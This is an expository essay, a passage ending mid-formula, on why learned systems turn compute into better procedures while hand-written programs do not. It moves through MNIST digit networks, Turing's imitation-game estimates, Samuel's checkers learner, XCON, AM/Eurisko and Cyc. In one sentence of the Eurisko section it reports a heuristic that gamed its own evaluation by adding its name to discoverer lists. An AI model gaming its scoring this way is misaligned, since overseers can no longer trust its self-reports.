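# Why learned systems can turn computing power into flexible intelligence and hand-written programs mostly cannot

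## What extra computing power does for a written program and for a learning one

*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) defines a computer program as a sequence of elementary instructions for performing a task. Programmers usually work out the steps and write them themselves, producing a hand-written program. To make a learned system, people collect examples of the task done correctly, or some other form of feedback, and run an automatic process that adjusts a set of numbers until they produce the right outputs. This process finds the procedure for the task, so nobody specifies it. Both kinds of program are software, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, which *Wasted large language models* (2026) describes as essentially sets of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds in a certain way.

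A hand-written program usually gives the same answers on a more powerful computer, only sooner. A system that learns can use the extra computing power to find a better procedure, including procedures that no programmer knows how to write.

Handwritten digits make a good test case because people read them easily but struggle to describe how. The standard collection, MNIST, holds 60,000 scanned digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each a grid of 28 by 28 grey pixels with its correct label. A system that learns from MNIST has parameters, or weights, which are the adjustable numbers that determine what it does with an image. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the system's outputs are. Inference is running the trained system on a new image without changing the parameters. The goal of training is generalisation, which means doing well on cases that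 were not in the training data. MNIST tests this fairly strictly because the test digits come from 250 people who wrote none of the training digits, according to *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits* in the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning.

Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a network, and researchers count it in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). A small network with about 80,000 parameters needs roughly 160,000 operations to classify one image of a digit, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Training takes about three times as many operations per image, because the computer must also work out how to correct the parameters. Thirty passes over 50,000 images make 1.5 million examples, so training takes about 700 billion operations in total.

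### Three things that compute can buy

Suppose the owner of a digit-reading program gets a machine 1,000 times faster. The most obvious benefit is speed. If the program took a second per envelope, it now takes a millisecond, but it still misreads every envelope it misread before.

Extra compute also allows a longer search, trying more possibilities and keeping the best by some test. To read a whole postcode, for example, a program has to cut the image into separate digits before it can name them. Neural Networks and Deep Learning describes one way to do this, which is to try many different cuts, score the pieces with the single-digit classifier, and keep the cut that gives the most confident readings. A machine 1,000 times faster can try 1,000 times as many cuts and will find good ones that it used to miss. But the rules stay the same, and the search is only as good as the scoring. If the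 classifier confidently reads the right half of an 8 as a 3, trying more cuts gives it more chances to make that mistake.

The remaining possibility is to use the extra calculation to find a better procedure for the task, which produces a different program.

The claim about learning is that extra computing power lets a system develop better procedures. A hand-written program gives faster answers with more computing power and, if its authors built it around search, better answers under fixed rules. Search is a large exception, and the main one, to the generalization that written programs cannot use extra computing power. For example, a chess program whose authors wrote every rule plays stronger moves when it has time to look further ahead.

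Like a written program, a trained system gives the same answers on a faster machine, only sooner. Training also just finishes sooner if the same network goes through the same examples for the same number of passes. The system improves when somebody uses the faster machine to train a bigger network, train on more examples or train for longer.

### Digit rules on a faster machine

The rule "one closed loop and no tail means 0" is a reasonable start for recognizing handwritten digits, but it rejects a 0 that isn't quite closed at the top or that ends with a flick of the pen, and it accepts a hurried 6 with hardly any tail. A machine a thousand times faster applies the rule in a thousandth of the time but misreads the same digits.

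Counting loops more carefully would not let a program tell all ten digits apart. Adcock, Carlsson and Carlsson (2013) point out in *The Ring of Algebraic Functions on Persistence Bar Codes* that three digits never have a loop, three always have one, one has two, and three vary with the writer's style. Garin and Tauzin (2019), in *A Topological "Reading" Lesson*, likewise get only three classes from loop counts. Both teams also recorded where each loop sits in the image, which separates a 6 from a 9. They designed these measurements by hand but used a learning algorithm to make the final decision.

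A programmer who wants to stay with rules has to keep adding them, and soon ends up in what *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* calls "a morass of exceptions and caveats and special cases". *Traditional Programming vs Machine Learning*, a notebook of runnable code, tests a crude rule for recognizing the digit 4, based on one handwritten example. The rule marks out four regions where the example's strokes fall, counts the white pixels in each, and accepts a new image as a 4 only if every region holds nearly as many. On the test digits it was right 88.56% of the time, while always answering "not a 4" would score about 90%. It found 4.28% of the actual 4s, whereas a small network trained on MNIST found 97.1%. The comparison is uneven because the rule is based on a single image.

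Carefully written rules do much better. Dash, Puhan and Panda (2018), in *Unconstrained handwritten digit recognition using perceptual shape primitives*, broke the outline of each digit into closures, smooth curves, protrusions and straight segments, and applied a set of classification rules to their arrangement. They reached 99.11% accuracy on MNIST, and between 97.96% and 99.66% on collections of Odia, Bangla and Arabic digits. A rule-based program can therefore read handwriting, but a faster computer would not make this one more accurate. Its accuracy depends heavily on the three researchers' understanding of shape, and they would have to devise better rules to raise it.

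### A learner on the same machine

A learned system does not necessarily improve with extra compute. The simplest learner in Neural Networks and Deep Learning classifies images of digits by darkness alone. It calculates the average darkness of each digit from the training images and assigns a new image to the digit with the nearest average. It gets 22.25% of the test digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. A thousand times more compute would barely improve its accuracy, because it has only ten parameters, one average for each digit.

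A neural network has room to grow. The textbook's first one feeds the 784 pixel values to a "hidden" layer of 30 units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of its inputs, squashes the result to a number between 0 and 1, and passes it on to ten output units, one per digit. The highest output is the answer. This makes 23,860 parameters, and they start out random. The loss is

$$C = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_x \| y(x) - a \|^2$$

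where *n* is the number of training images, *a* is the list of ten outputs for image *x*, and *y(x)* is the list it should have produced: 1 for the correct digit, 0 for the other nine. Counting mistakes would seem more natural. The trouble is that a tiny change to one weight usually leaves the number of mistakes exactly where it was, and so gives no hint of which way to move. The loss above responds smoothly to every weight. Training can therefore shift each weight *w* a little in the direction that lowers the loss, over and over:

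$$w \rightarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial C}{\partial w}$$

The method is called gradient descent, and the number η sets the size of the step. The network classified 9,129 of the 10,000 test digits correctly after one pass through the training images, and 9,542 (95.42%) at its best, 28 passes later. A network with 100 hidden units instead of 30, which meant changing one number in the code, reached 96.59%. Results vary between runs and these are the best of three, so a gain of about one percentage point is only suggestive.

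In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) trained plain networks of different sizes on a graphics card, which did the necessary arithmetic about 40 times faster than an ordinary processor.

| Parameters | Hidden layers | Training time | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.34 million | 2 | 23.4 hours | 0.49% |
| 3.26 million | 3 | 44.2 hours | 0.46% |
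| 6.69 million | 4 | 66.7 hours | 0.41% |
| 12.11 million | 5 | 114.5 hours | 0.35% |
| 8.86 million | 9 | 107.7 hours | 0.44% |

Without the graphics card, the largest network would have taken about half a year to train. A network of that size also needs more examples than MNIST contains, or it will fit the quirks of the ones it has. The program used computing power to generate more examples by rotating, stretching and warping all 60,000 digits afresh before every pass, so the network hardly ever received the same image twice.

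A machine 1,000 times faster lets a learner fit more parameters to more examples. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the product of the two, so a thousandfold increase covers about 30 times as many of each. More parameters don't always help, since the nine-layer network in the table has more than the four-layer one and did slightly worse. The fall in the error rate from 0.49% to 0.35% amounts to 14 digits in 10,000, and some of that may be luck. Still, the four networks with the tapering design improve in order of size, and nobody had to write anything new about digits to get from one to the next.

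### What people still write

People write the learning program by hand. The digit-reading program in Neural Networks and Deep Learning has 74 lines, excluding comments. Those lines set random starting weights, shuffle the examples, compute outputs and adjust the weights. None of them describes the shape of a digit. The same code could learn to sort leaves if it were given small labelled pictures of ten kinds of leaf. Everything specific to reading digits is in the 23,860 parameters, which the program learns from examples.

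Bengio, LeCun and Hinton make the same distinction in *Deep Learning for AI*. In AI's logic-inspired tradition, people design the rules of inference and the symbolic expressions those rules work on, while in the brain-inspired tradition they design (or evolve) the rules for changing connection strengths, and training sets the strengths.

Learning still depends on some human judgement, such as the choice of step size η. With η at 0.001 instead of 3, the textbook's 100-unit network read only 2,142 test digits correctly after 30 passes, and with η at 100 its 30-unit network did no better than guessing. Cireşan and colleagues also used their knowledge of digits when they made new examples, rotating 1s and 7s by smaller angles than other digits because the two look alike.

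Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who then led AI work at Tesla, gave an early and popular statement of this view in 2017. He called hand-written code "Software 1.0" and neural networks, whose weights take the place of written instructions, "Software 2.0". *Agility in Software 2.0* (2021) gives the practical argument that for many tasks, people find it easier to collect and label good examples than to write the function that maps inputs to outputs. Karpathy later said that Software 1.0 easily automates what people can specify and Software 2.0 easily automates what they can verify, a sharper contrast that O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* takes up. Digit recognition fits this contrast well, since hardly anyone can specify what a 4 looks like, but checking an answer against a label is trivial.

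In *Is deep learning a new kind of programming*, Tomas Petricek (2020) argues that whether a learned program is a new kind of program depends on what people do with it. He compares learned and hand-written programs operation by operation. Running them is nearly the same, since in both cases a machine carries out a long sequence of instructions on some input, so a faster machine speeds up both in the same way. Building them is different, because programmers write the logic of a hand-written program but adapt a learned program's numbers to sample data. When a program is built by learning, computing power can substitute for a programmer's effort.

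Learned systems are also harder to understand and check than ordinary programs. One can learn why an ordinary program does something by reading the code or asking whoever wrote it, and with enough work one can prove that it meets its specification. To account for a single weight in a deep network, one would have to go back through the entire training process. Petricek grants that very large ordinary programs are hard to understand too. But a postal service that replaces its rules with a network should expect to misread fewer envelopes and to explain the remaining errors less well.

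### "Flexible" and "scalable"

Flexible intelligence means doing well on many tasks, including new ones, without new code for each. The trained digit network has none by that standard. It labels even a letter A as a digit, because digits are its only possible outputs. Its learning code is more adaptable, but for each new task someone must still gather labelled examples and train again from random weights. Bengio and colleagues warn that training on labelled examples tends to produce specialised systems like this, which are often brittle outside the narrow domain of their training. A learner can therefore use compute to find a much better procedure that is still narrow.

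Compute is a scalable input if more of it keeps improving results without a matching increase in human work. This condition is easily broken. If doubling the size of a network requires twice as many hand-labelled images, the work has only moved from programmers to labellers. On MNIST, researchers avoided extra labelling by using warped copies of existing digits, but this worked only because people know which distortions leave a digit readable. Building the machines also takes human work. Karpathy argues in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that computing infrastructure and the software around it have limited progress in deep learning for decades, and that much of the credit for its advances belongs to thousands of engineers. That work is vast, but a faster chip helps every learning program that runs on it, while a hand-written rule about closed loops helps only programs that read characters.

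Digit recognition cannot show whether results keep improving with more computing power, because almost no errors are left to remove. The best network that Cireşan and colleagues trained missed 35 test images, many of them ambiguous or missing parts of strokes, and its second guess was correct for 30 of the 35. They concluded that hardware progress, which they put at a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade for the same money, "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". Testing that idea requires a task with far more room for improvement.

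## 1950 to 1967: Turing's proposal and Samuel's checkers program

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, a test of whether a machine could hold a conversation, a task that leaves far more room for improvement than reading digits. In his "imitation game" an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Turing expected that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Most of the paper deals with objections to this idea, but in the last part Turing asks how such a program could be produced.

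### Sixty programmers for fifty years

Turing first estimated how much storage a machine would need to play the imitation game. Estimates of the brain's capacity ran from 10<sup>10</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> binary digits, or bits. He leaned towards the low end and thought that most of it was probably used for visual impressions, so he would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10<sup>9</sup> bits, half his figure for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Manchester computer he was using held only about 165,000 bits, but he expected engineers to make up the difference. He thought that machines were probably fast enough already and that the hard part would be programming them.

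He wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day. Sixty people working at that rate for fifty years, without a day off, would produce

$$60 \times 50 \times 365 \times 1{,}000 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{9}$$

digits. That just covers the requirement, provided that "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". Turing remarked that some faster method seemed desirable.

Turing's alternative was to write a program that simulates a child's mind, and then teach it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and hoped the mechanism would be small enough to program easily. He expected the teaching to take roughly as much work as bringing up a child, which is much less than 3,000 person-years. He didn't expect to get the child program right at the first attempt, so an experimenter would have to teach one version, see how well it learned and try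 another. This process would resemble evolution but be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy.

A present-day language model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters, each stored in 8 bits, takes up 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. At the same rate, Turing's sixty workers would need about 365,000 years to write it. Some current models are larger. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes one with 1.6 trillion parameters, and Kimi reports 2.8 trillion for its K3 model of the same year.

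The comparison is loose because not all stored digits carry information. The larger DeepSeek model keeps many of its parameters in 4 bits each, which would halve the writing time for those parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small language models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so the models could predict them only by memorising them. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, arrived at 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with 8 bits of storage. At 2 bits per parameter, the workers would finish in about 91,000 years.

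Neither measurement shows how long an equivalent hand-written program would have to be. Short programs can produce a great deal of behaviour, so a much shorter one might do what these models do. But even if the estimate of 365,000 years is a hundred times too high, writing the program would take more than 3,000 years.

### Learning as search

Turing wanted to save programmers' time, so his calculation does not depend on faster computers. He also remarked that learning can be regarded as a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher "or some other criterion". This connects learning with computing power, because a faster machine can search further.

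Turing compared two search methods using the puzzle of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. One can try 51, 52 and so on until reaching the answer, 81, or draw numbers at random. He preferred random trials for learning, because many different behaviours would probably satisfy the teacher, and a systematic search might have to get through an enormous block of failures before reaching any of them. Gradient descent, which trained the digit networks, is much more efficient than either method.

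Turing also saw that rewards and punishments carry little information. A pupil taught only by them receives at most one bit from each, so a billion bits would take almost 32 years at one reward or punishment per second. His example was a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. He therefore wanted other channels, such as a language for giving the machine orders. (The limit matters again for recent models that learn from scores on their own attempts.) He had tried rewards and punishments on a simple child machine of his own and taught it a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

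Turing also observed that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" it. In ordinary computing, the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing used this contrast to argue against the view that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

### How Samuel's program played

Arthur Samuel of IBM tested learning on the game of checkers (draughts) in his spare time. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he gave much the same motive as Turing: without learning, a programmer has to specify every method in exact detail, which is slow and costly. Checkers has simple rules, but no machine can play it by searching every possible sequence of moves. Samuel estimated that a complete search would involve about 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move, which would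 take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries at three choices per nanosecond.

The program instead looked a few moves ahead. It generated every legal move, every reply to each, and so on, usually to a depth of at least three moves, and further wherever a capture or an exchange was pending. It then scored the positions at the ends of these lines and worked backwards using the minimax procedure, which assumes the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Suppose one move leads to a score of +6 or −4, depending on the reply, and another leads to +1 or +2. The program plays the second, because its worst outcome is +1 rather than −4.

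The scores came from an evaluation function, which Samuel called the scoring polynomial:

$$\text{score} = w_0 f_0 + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots + w_{16} f_{16}$$

Each *f* measures how the two sides compare on some feature of the position, such as the number of squares they can move to or their control of the centre, and each *w* is the weight of that feature. The term *f*<sub>0</sub> is the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary men. Samuel fixed that term himself because it defined the program's goal. If he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers.

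### Two ways of learning checkers

In rote learning, the program saved positions from its games along with the scores its look-ahead had given them. When a later three-move search reached a saved position, the saved score already reflected a search three moves beyond it, so the program effectively looked six moves ahead while searching only three. It could then save the new score and use it to look even further ahead in future games.

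After storing about 53,000 positions, the program played a very good opening and recognized most won and lost endings well in advance. Its middle game had hardly improved, because middle-game positions seldom repeat. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that a noticeably better middle game would need at least 20 times as many stored positions.

His other method was to adjust the weights, so that experience with one position would affect how the program scored others. He had the program play against itself as Alpha, which changed its polynomial during each game, and Beta, which kept its polynomial fixed. At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had given the board one turn earlier with the score it now got by looking ahead. Samuel treated the newer score as the better estimate because it took more moves into account. If it was higher, the earlier score had been too low,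 and the terms that had counted in Alpha's favour should have had more weight; if it was lower, they should have had less.

The program kept a running record of how often the sign of each term agreed with the sign of these corrections, and used that record to set the weights. It used 16 terms at a time and replaced those that seemed useless with terms from a reserve of 22. When Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's polynomial to Beta. After Alpha had lost several times, usually three, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero so that Alpha would not stay stuck with poor weights.

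This method uses computation to improve the evaluation function without a human teacher, because the search supplies the corrections. Its weakness is that the program learns only to make its evaluations consistent with each other, and consistent evaluations can still be wrong. Samuel noticed that the program might base its scores on a quantity that never changes, such as the number of squares on the board, which would make them perfectly consistent but useless for judging who was winning. The fixed term for pieces in the evaluation function prevented this.

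In the first series of 28 games, the program played extremely poorly at first. Fairly good amateurs who tried it between games 15 and 21 found it "tricky but beatable", and by the end it was described as a better-than-average player, though its learning was erratic. Samuel then made its adjustments more cautious and ran a second series, which was much steadier. After 13 or 14 games of that series, the program detected that many of its weights had started with the wrong sign. Samuel concluded that a computer could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better checkers than the person who programmed it.

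That was a striking result in 1959, although the standard was not high. Samuel admitted in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* (1967) that he was "not a very good checker player". He had refused to give the program standard openings or other ready-made playing technique, which counts in favour of learning. Its play had odd gaps. After 28 games, for example, it still couldn't win with two kings against one if the lone king sat in a double corner.

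### Why it did not reach master level

By 1967 the program was much stronger, but masters still beat it. In a 1965 match, the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four games played by mail and drew one hurried game played over the board. K. D. Hanson, the Pacific Coast champion, beat later versions twice.

Slow machines were part of the reason. The IBM 704 needed 7.5 milliseconds to score a position with 16 terms, so in the usual 30 seconds per move it could score at most 4,000 positions. Alpha-beta pruning, a hand-written search rule, partly made up for this. The program stops examining a move as soon as one reply shows that the move is worse than an alternative it has already found, which saves work without changing the final choice. Samuel calculated that under ideal conditions the program could look about ten moves ahead in five minutes, where a full search would take over 1,000 hours.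 In real games, pruning could still cut the work a thousandfold or more.

Slow machines also limited how much the program could learn. It changed its polynomial about 560 times over the first series of 28 games, whereas the small digit network went through 1.5 million examples. For the later work, Samuel stored about 250,000 positions from master games on magnetic tape. The program could study these at 300 to 600 moves a minute, compared with roughly one a minute in actual play.

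This gave him a way to test whether more experience was enough. He compared the polynomial with a new evaluation method, the signature table, using the same 27 features and master games. The polynomial is a weighted sum that gives each feature a fixed weight regardless of the others, so it cannot represent, for example, that holding the centre matters more when the back row is safe. A signature table stores a separate learned value for every combination of a few features, and further tables combine the results. In the table below, a score of 1 would mean that an evaluation always rated the master's move above every alternative, and −1 that it never did.

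| Master moves studied | Polynomial | Signature tables |
|---|---|---|
| 1,272 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 10,762 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 50,294 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| 183,877 | 0.26 | 0.48 |

The polynomial stopped improving after about 50,000 moves, despite training on more than 130,000 more. The tables could use the extra moves, but they needed far more memory and more examples to fill their entries, and they also levelled off, at a score of 0.48. A perfect score was unrealistic because a position often has more than one good move, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining gap was due to the features.

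Samuel blamed the program's features for the early plateau in self-play. People had written the list of features, and playing more games could change the weights or swap one listed feature for another, but it could not add a missing concept. Samuel had tried and failed to define some of the ideas that experts seemed to use. He consulted some of the best players in the world, and most of them could not explain what they knew, let alone in terms a programmer could use. He had also tried, without success, to score positions by abstract measures that ignored the usual concepts of checkers. Chess programs eventually learned their own features, but in 1967 Samuel wrote that getting his program to generate its own was as far off as it had seemed in 1959.

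## 1965 to 1995: expert systems, Cyc and the cost of writing knowledge down

Samuel's checkers program stopped improving partly because nobody could state what expert players knew in terms a programmer could use. From the mid-1960s, many AI researchers treated writing down such expert knowledge as their main job. In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum and colleagues at Stanford University began work on Dendral, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. Feigenbaum came to believe that a program's ability depends far more on the knowledge it contains about its subject than on its method of reasoning. He and the computer scientist Douglas Lenat later called this the knowledge principle in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*. If they were right, the way to build an intelligent machine was to find out what people know and write it down.

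Researchers called the resulting programs expert systems. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) defines them as programs that solve problems by applying substantial knowledge of a specific area. Programmers write them by hand, but usually keep the knowledge, in the form of rules, separate from the code that applies it.

A good argument for the knowledge principle is that knowledge can replace search. A task of 1,000 steps with three ways to continue at each has 3<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>477</sup>, possible sequences, and no computer will ever try them all. Someone who knows enough to pick a correct continuation every time needs only 1,000 steps. The most famous expert system did a job with roughly this many steps and choices for a computer manufacturer.

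### How XCON configured a computer

Digital Equipment Corporation let customers choose the parts of its VAX-11/780 computer from a list of about 400, so nearly every order was different. A typical system had 90 components, including cabinets, disk drives and cables, and someone had to add any parts the customer had forgotten and work out where everything went. Digital had tried to automate this work with ordinary programs and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then wrote R1, which Digital called XCON.

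XCON kept a list of facts about the current order in its working memory. It compared the conditions of every rule with those facts, chose one rule whose conditions all held, and carried out that rule's actions, which changed the facts. Then it started again with the new facts. When two rules matched and one of them took more of the facts into account, the program chose the more specific one. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, gives a rule for disk drives that can connect to two controllers. In plainer words, it runs:

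> IF the current job is attaching devices to controllers, a dual-port disk drive is unattached, the type of controller it needs is known, two controllers of that type have nothing attached, and the number of devices they can support is known, THEN attach the drive to both controllers, and record that the two form a pair and that each supports one device.

Once this rule has fired, the drive is attached, so the rule no longer matches it, and rules about later steps may begin to match. An average order took 1,056 rule firings and 2.5 minutes of computer time. The program rarely had to undo a step, because the rules contained enough knowledge to choose correctly. The one exception was arranging certain circuit boards, where it sometimes had to try several sequences.

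In late 1979 six experts checked XCON's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year, according to the teaching notes *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Few expert systems reached daily use. Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal (1987), in *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support*, counted theirs among the "very few" rule-based systems that had done so.

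### Keeping the rules up to date

McDermott built the first version in about three months, and it could configure simple orders. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how it grew after that, and people at Digital and elsewhere reported later counts.

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
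| Mid-1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | Polit |
| 1986 | 3,500 | Bobrow and colleagues |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

Some of this growth came from giving XCON more to do, such as configuring other computers and planning where to put the cabinets in a room. But Bobrow and colleagues attribute nearly half of the rules added by 1986 to refining what the program already did.

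The rules also went out of date. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) report in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year, or about 12 per working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new rule language. Much of the trouble came from changes in Digital's products. Wright (1993) cites Digital's estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside Digital, Polit judged that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

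### AM and Eurisko

Meanwhile, Lenat had tried to write a program that could produce new knowledge by itself. His program AM, finished in 1976, started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for exploring them. One was to consider studying a slightly more general version of any concept that had very few examples. AM invented concepts by altering the short programs that defined existing ones, and worked on whatever its heuristics scored as most interesting. It rediscovered the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

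AM then stopped producing new ideas and went back to elementary arithmetic. By Lenat's rough count, each discovery drew on about 24 heuristics and each heuristic contributed to about 24 discoveries, so a fixed set of heuristics would yield about one discovery per heuristic. More computer time could not raise that number. Lenat and Brown (1983), in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed the limit to AM's inability to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Samuel's program had been limited in a similar way, because it could reweight its features but not invent new ones.

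Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could therefore alter its heuristics too. It ran overnight on problems from several fields, and in the morning, according to Johnson, Lenat encouraged the promising conjectures and weeded out mistakes. In 1981 it designed a fleet for a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96, mostly slow, heavily armoured ones with many small weapons, and it won. Eurisko won again in 1982 under changed rules. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the victory and the program 40%, but the hand-written program had still used about 1,300 hours of computing to produce a design that he had not thought of.

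Eurisko also stalled, because it soon exhausted its heuristics for improving heuristics. A small change to the definition of a mathematical function often gives another sensible function, but a small change to a heuristic usually gives nonsense. The digit networks avoided this problem because their loss changes smoothly with every weight. Eurisko's evaluation of its own work was also unreliable. One of its heuristics earned nearly the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable conjecture appeared.

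### Cyc

Lenat thought that people avoid this kind of exhaustion by drawing analogies from a vast stock of everyday knowledge. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled that in about 1983 he noticed almost every branch of AI hitting "the same brick wall", a lack of common sense. In 1984 he started Cyc, a project to write common sense down.

Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, argues that a program could not learn common sense from scratch by reading, because it needs common sense to understand text. To understand "the box is in the pen", for example, a reader must know how big boxes and writing pens are to see that "pen" means an enclosure. Lenat's solution was to have people enter the first million facts and rules by hand, after which Cyc would have enough common sense to collect the rest from text. He expected Cyc to begin doing so in the mid-1990s.

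Textbooks and encyclopedias seldom state the knowledge Cyc needed, because their writers assume that readers already have it. Lenat's examples include that people have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table. Even such plain statements have exceptions. For example, one can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. The project's staff first gave each statement a numerical certainty, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. They then treated most statements as true by default within a stated context, and had the program weigh arguments for and against a conclusion.

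By 1995 Cyc contained about a million hand-written statements, which had taken 100 person-years of work. Lenat had very high hopes that it would learn from text within ten years, but it did not. Liu (2025), in *Cyc*, estimates that the project eventually produced about 30 million assertions and took about 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. That is two-thirds of the person-years Turing estimated for a whole thinking machine. The totals are approximate because Lenat's company was secretive and Liu had to piece them together from scattered public statements.

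Cyc did find customers. WIRED's *One Genius' Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reports that Goldman Sachs used it to monitor its computer systems and that the Cleveland Clinic tried it in medical research. A leaked document suggested that the US National Security Agency had used it to look for terrorist threats in communications data. Liu argues that the known commercial uses relied on standard methods that other companies also sold, and that nothing suggests Cyc's common sense gave it an advantage.

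Defending Cyc in 1995, Lenat wrote that he and his colleague Mary Shepherd had started it "knowing we had little chance of success", because they saw no other way. His forecasts once the work was under way were far more confident. He also objected to judging Cyc by the number of its rules, since a good general rule can replace many specific ones. For example, Cyc had a rule that two professions are probably unrelated unless one is a specialisation of the other, which saved entering a million statements like "surgeons are rarely masons".

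Lenat's case depended on the alternatives failing. He wrote in 1995 that learning and language understanding "would probably never scale up". That was a defensible bet in 1984, when learning programs had little data and slow machines, but it turned out to be wrong. Language models trained on text now interpret sentences like the one about the pen without anyone entering the sizes of boxes. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, still considers Cyc "a magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. The ambition survives in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), in which more than thirty researchers set out plans for a new general store of knowledge.

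### Why faster computers did not help

Digital wanted XCON to run faster. By August 1980 it took 15 minutes to configure an average order, because orders had become more complex and the program had moved to a slower machine. Engineers rewrote the software that applied the rules, and McDermott expected this to cut the time to about 1.5 minutes. The faster program would still make the same mistakes, because it would use the same rules.

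Researchers called the shortage of usable expert knowledge the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Correcting a rule took experts' time. In the 1979 test, XCON configured an order in 2.5 minutes, and experts then needed at least an hour to check it. Writing knowledge for Cyc was also slow. A hundred person-years for a million statements is about 12 minutes per statement, assuming 2,000 working hours a year. Liu estimates that the cost per assertion later fell about sevenfold, perhaps because many later assertions came from business rules that customers had already written down. Over thirty years, the amount of computing that the same money could buy grew about a millionfold, even at the lower of the rates that Cireşan and colleagues gave.

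Experts cannot state much of what they know, so more interviews would not have removed the problem. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in 1966 that we can know more than we can tell. Most people can ride a bicycle or recognise a face without being able to say how. Digital's experts swore that they had told McDermott everything relevant to two parts of the job, but he later found that they hadn't. They could supply the missing knowledge only when they saw the program make a mistake. Special cases needed twice as many rules as the basic task, which nobody had expected.

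Rules also affect one another. A new rule can take over cases that an older one handled correctly, or change a fact that other rules depend on. With *n* rules there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict:

$$\frac{250 \times 249}{2} = 31{,}125 \qquad\qquad \frac{6{,}200 \times 6{,}199}{2} \approx 19.2 \text{ million}$$

Most pairs of rules in XCON never interacted, because each rule belonged to a particular subtask. In the early years, McDermott found additions easy and added whole new abilities with almost no change to the existing rules. But piecemeal additions also left the program convoluted, which he blamed on "our current ignorance of how to build programs that can learn". Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) wrote in *A Knowledge-Based Configurator That Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* that Digital's product knowledge had proved too complex for one person to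 maintain.

Rules that are sensible individually can combine to give a silly answer. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. It had a rule that bronze remains bronze whether solid or liquid, and it applied the same reasoning to the statue. Nobody had thought to enter the fact that a statue has to keep its shape.

Longer reasoning cannot supply a missing rule like that one. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Douglas Lenat*, Lenat described logic as a way for a mechanical procedure to grind out the conclusions that follow from the information it has. Let *K* be everything people have entered, Cn(*K*) everything that follows from it, and *D<sub>t</sub>*(*K*) what a program can derive in time *t*. In ordinary logic,

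$$D_t(K) \subseteq \mathrm{Cn}(K) \quad \text{for every } t$$

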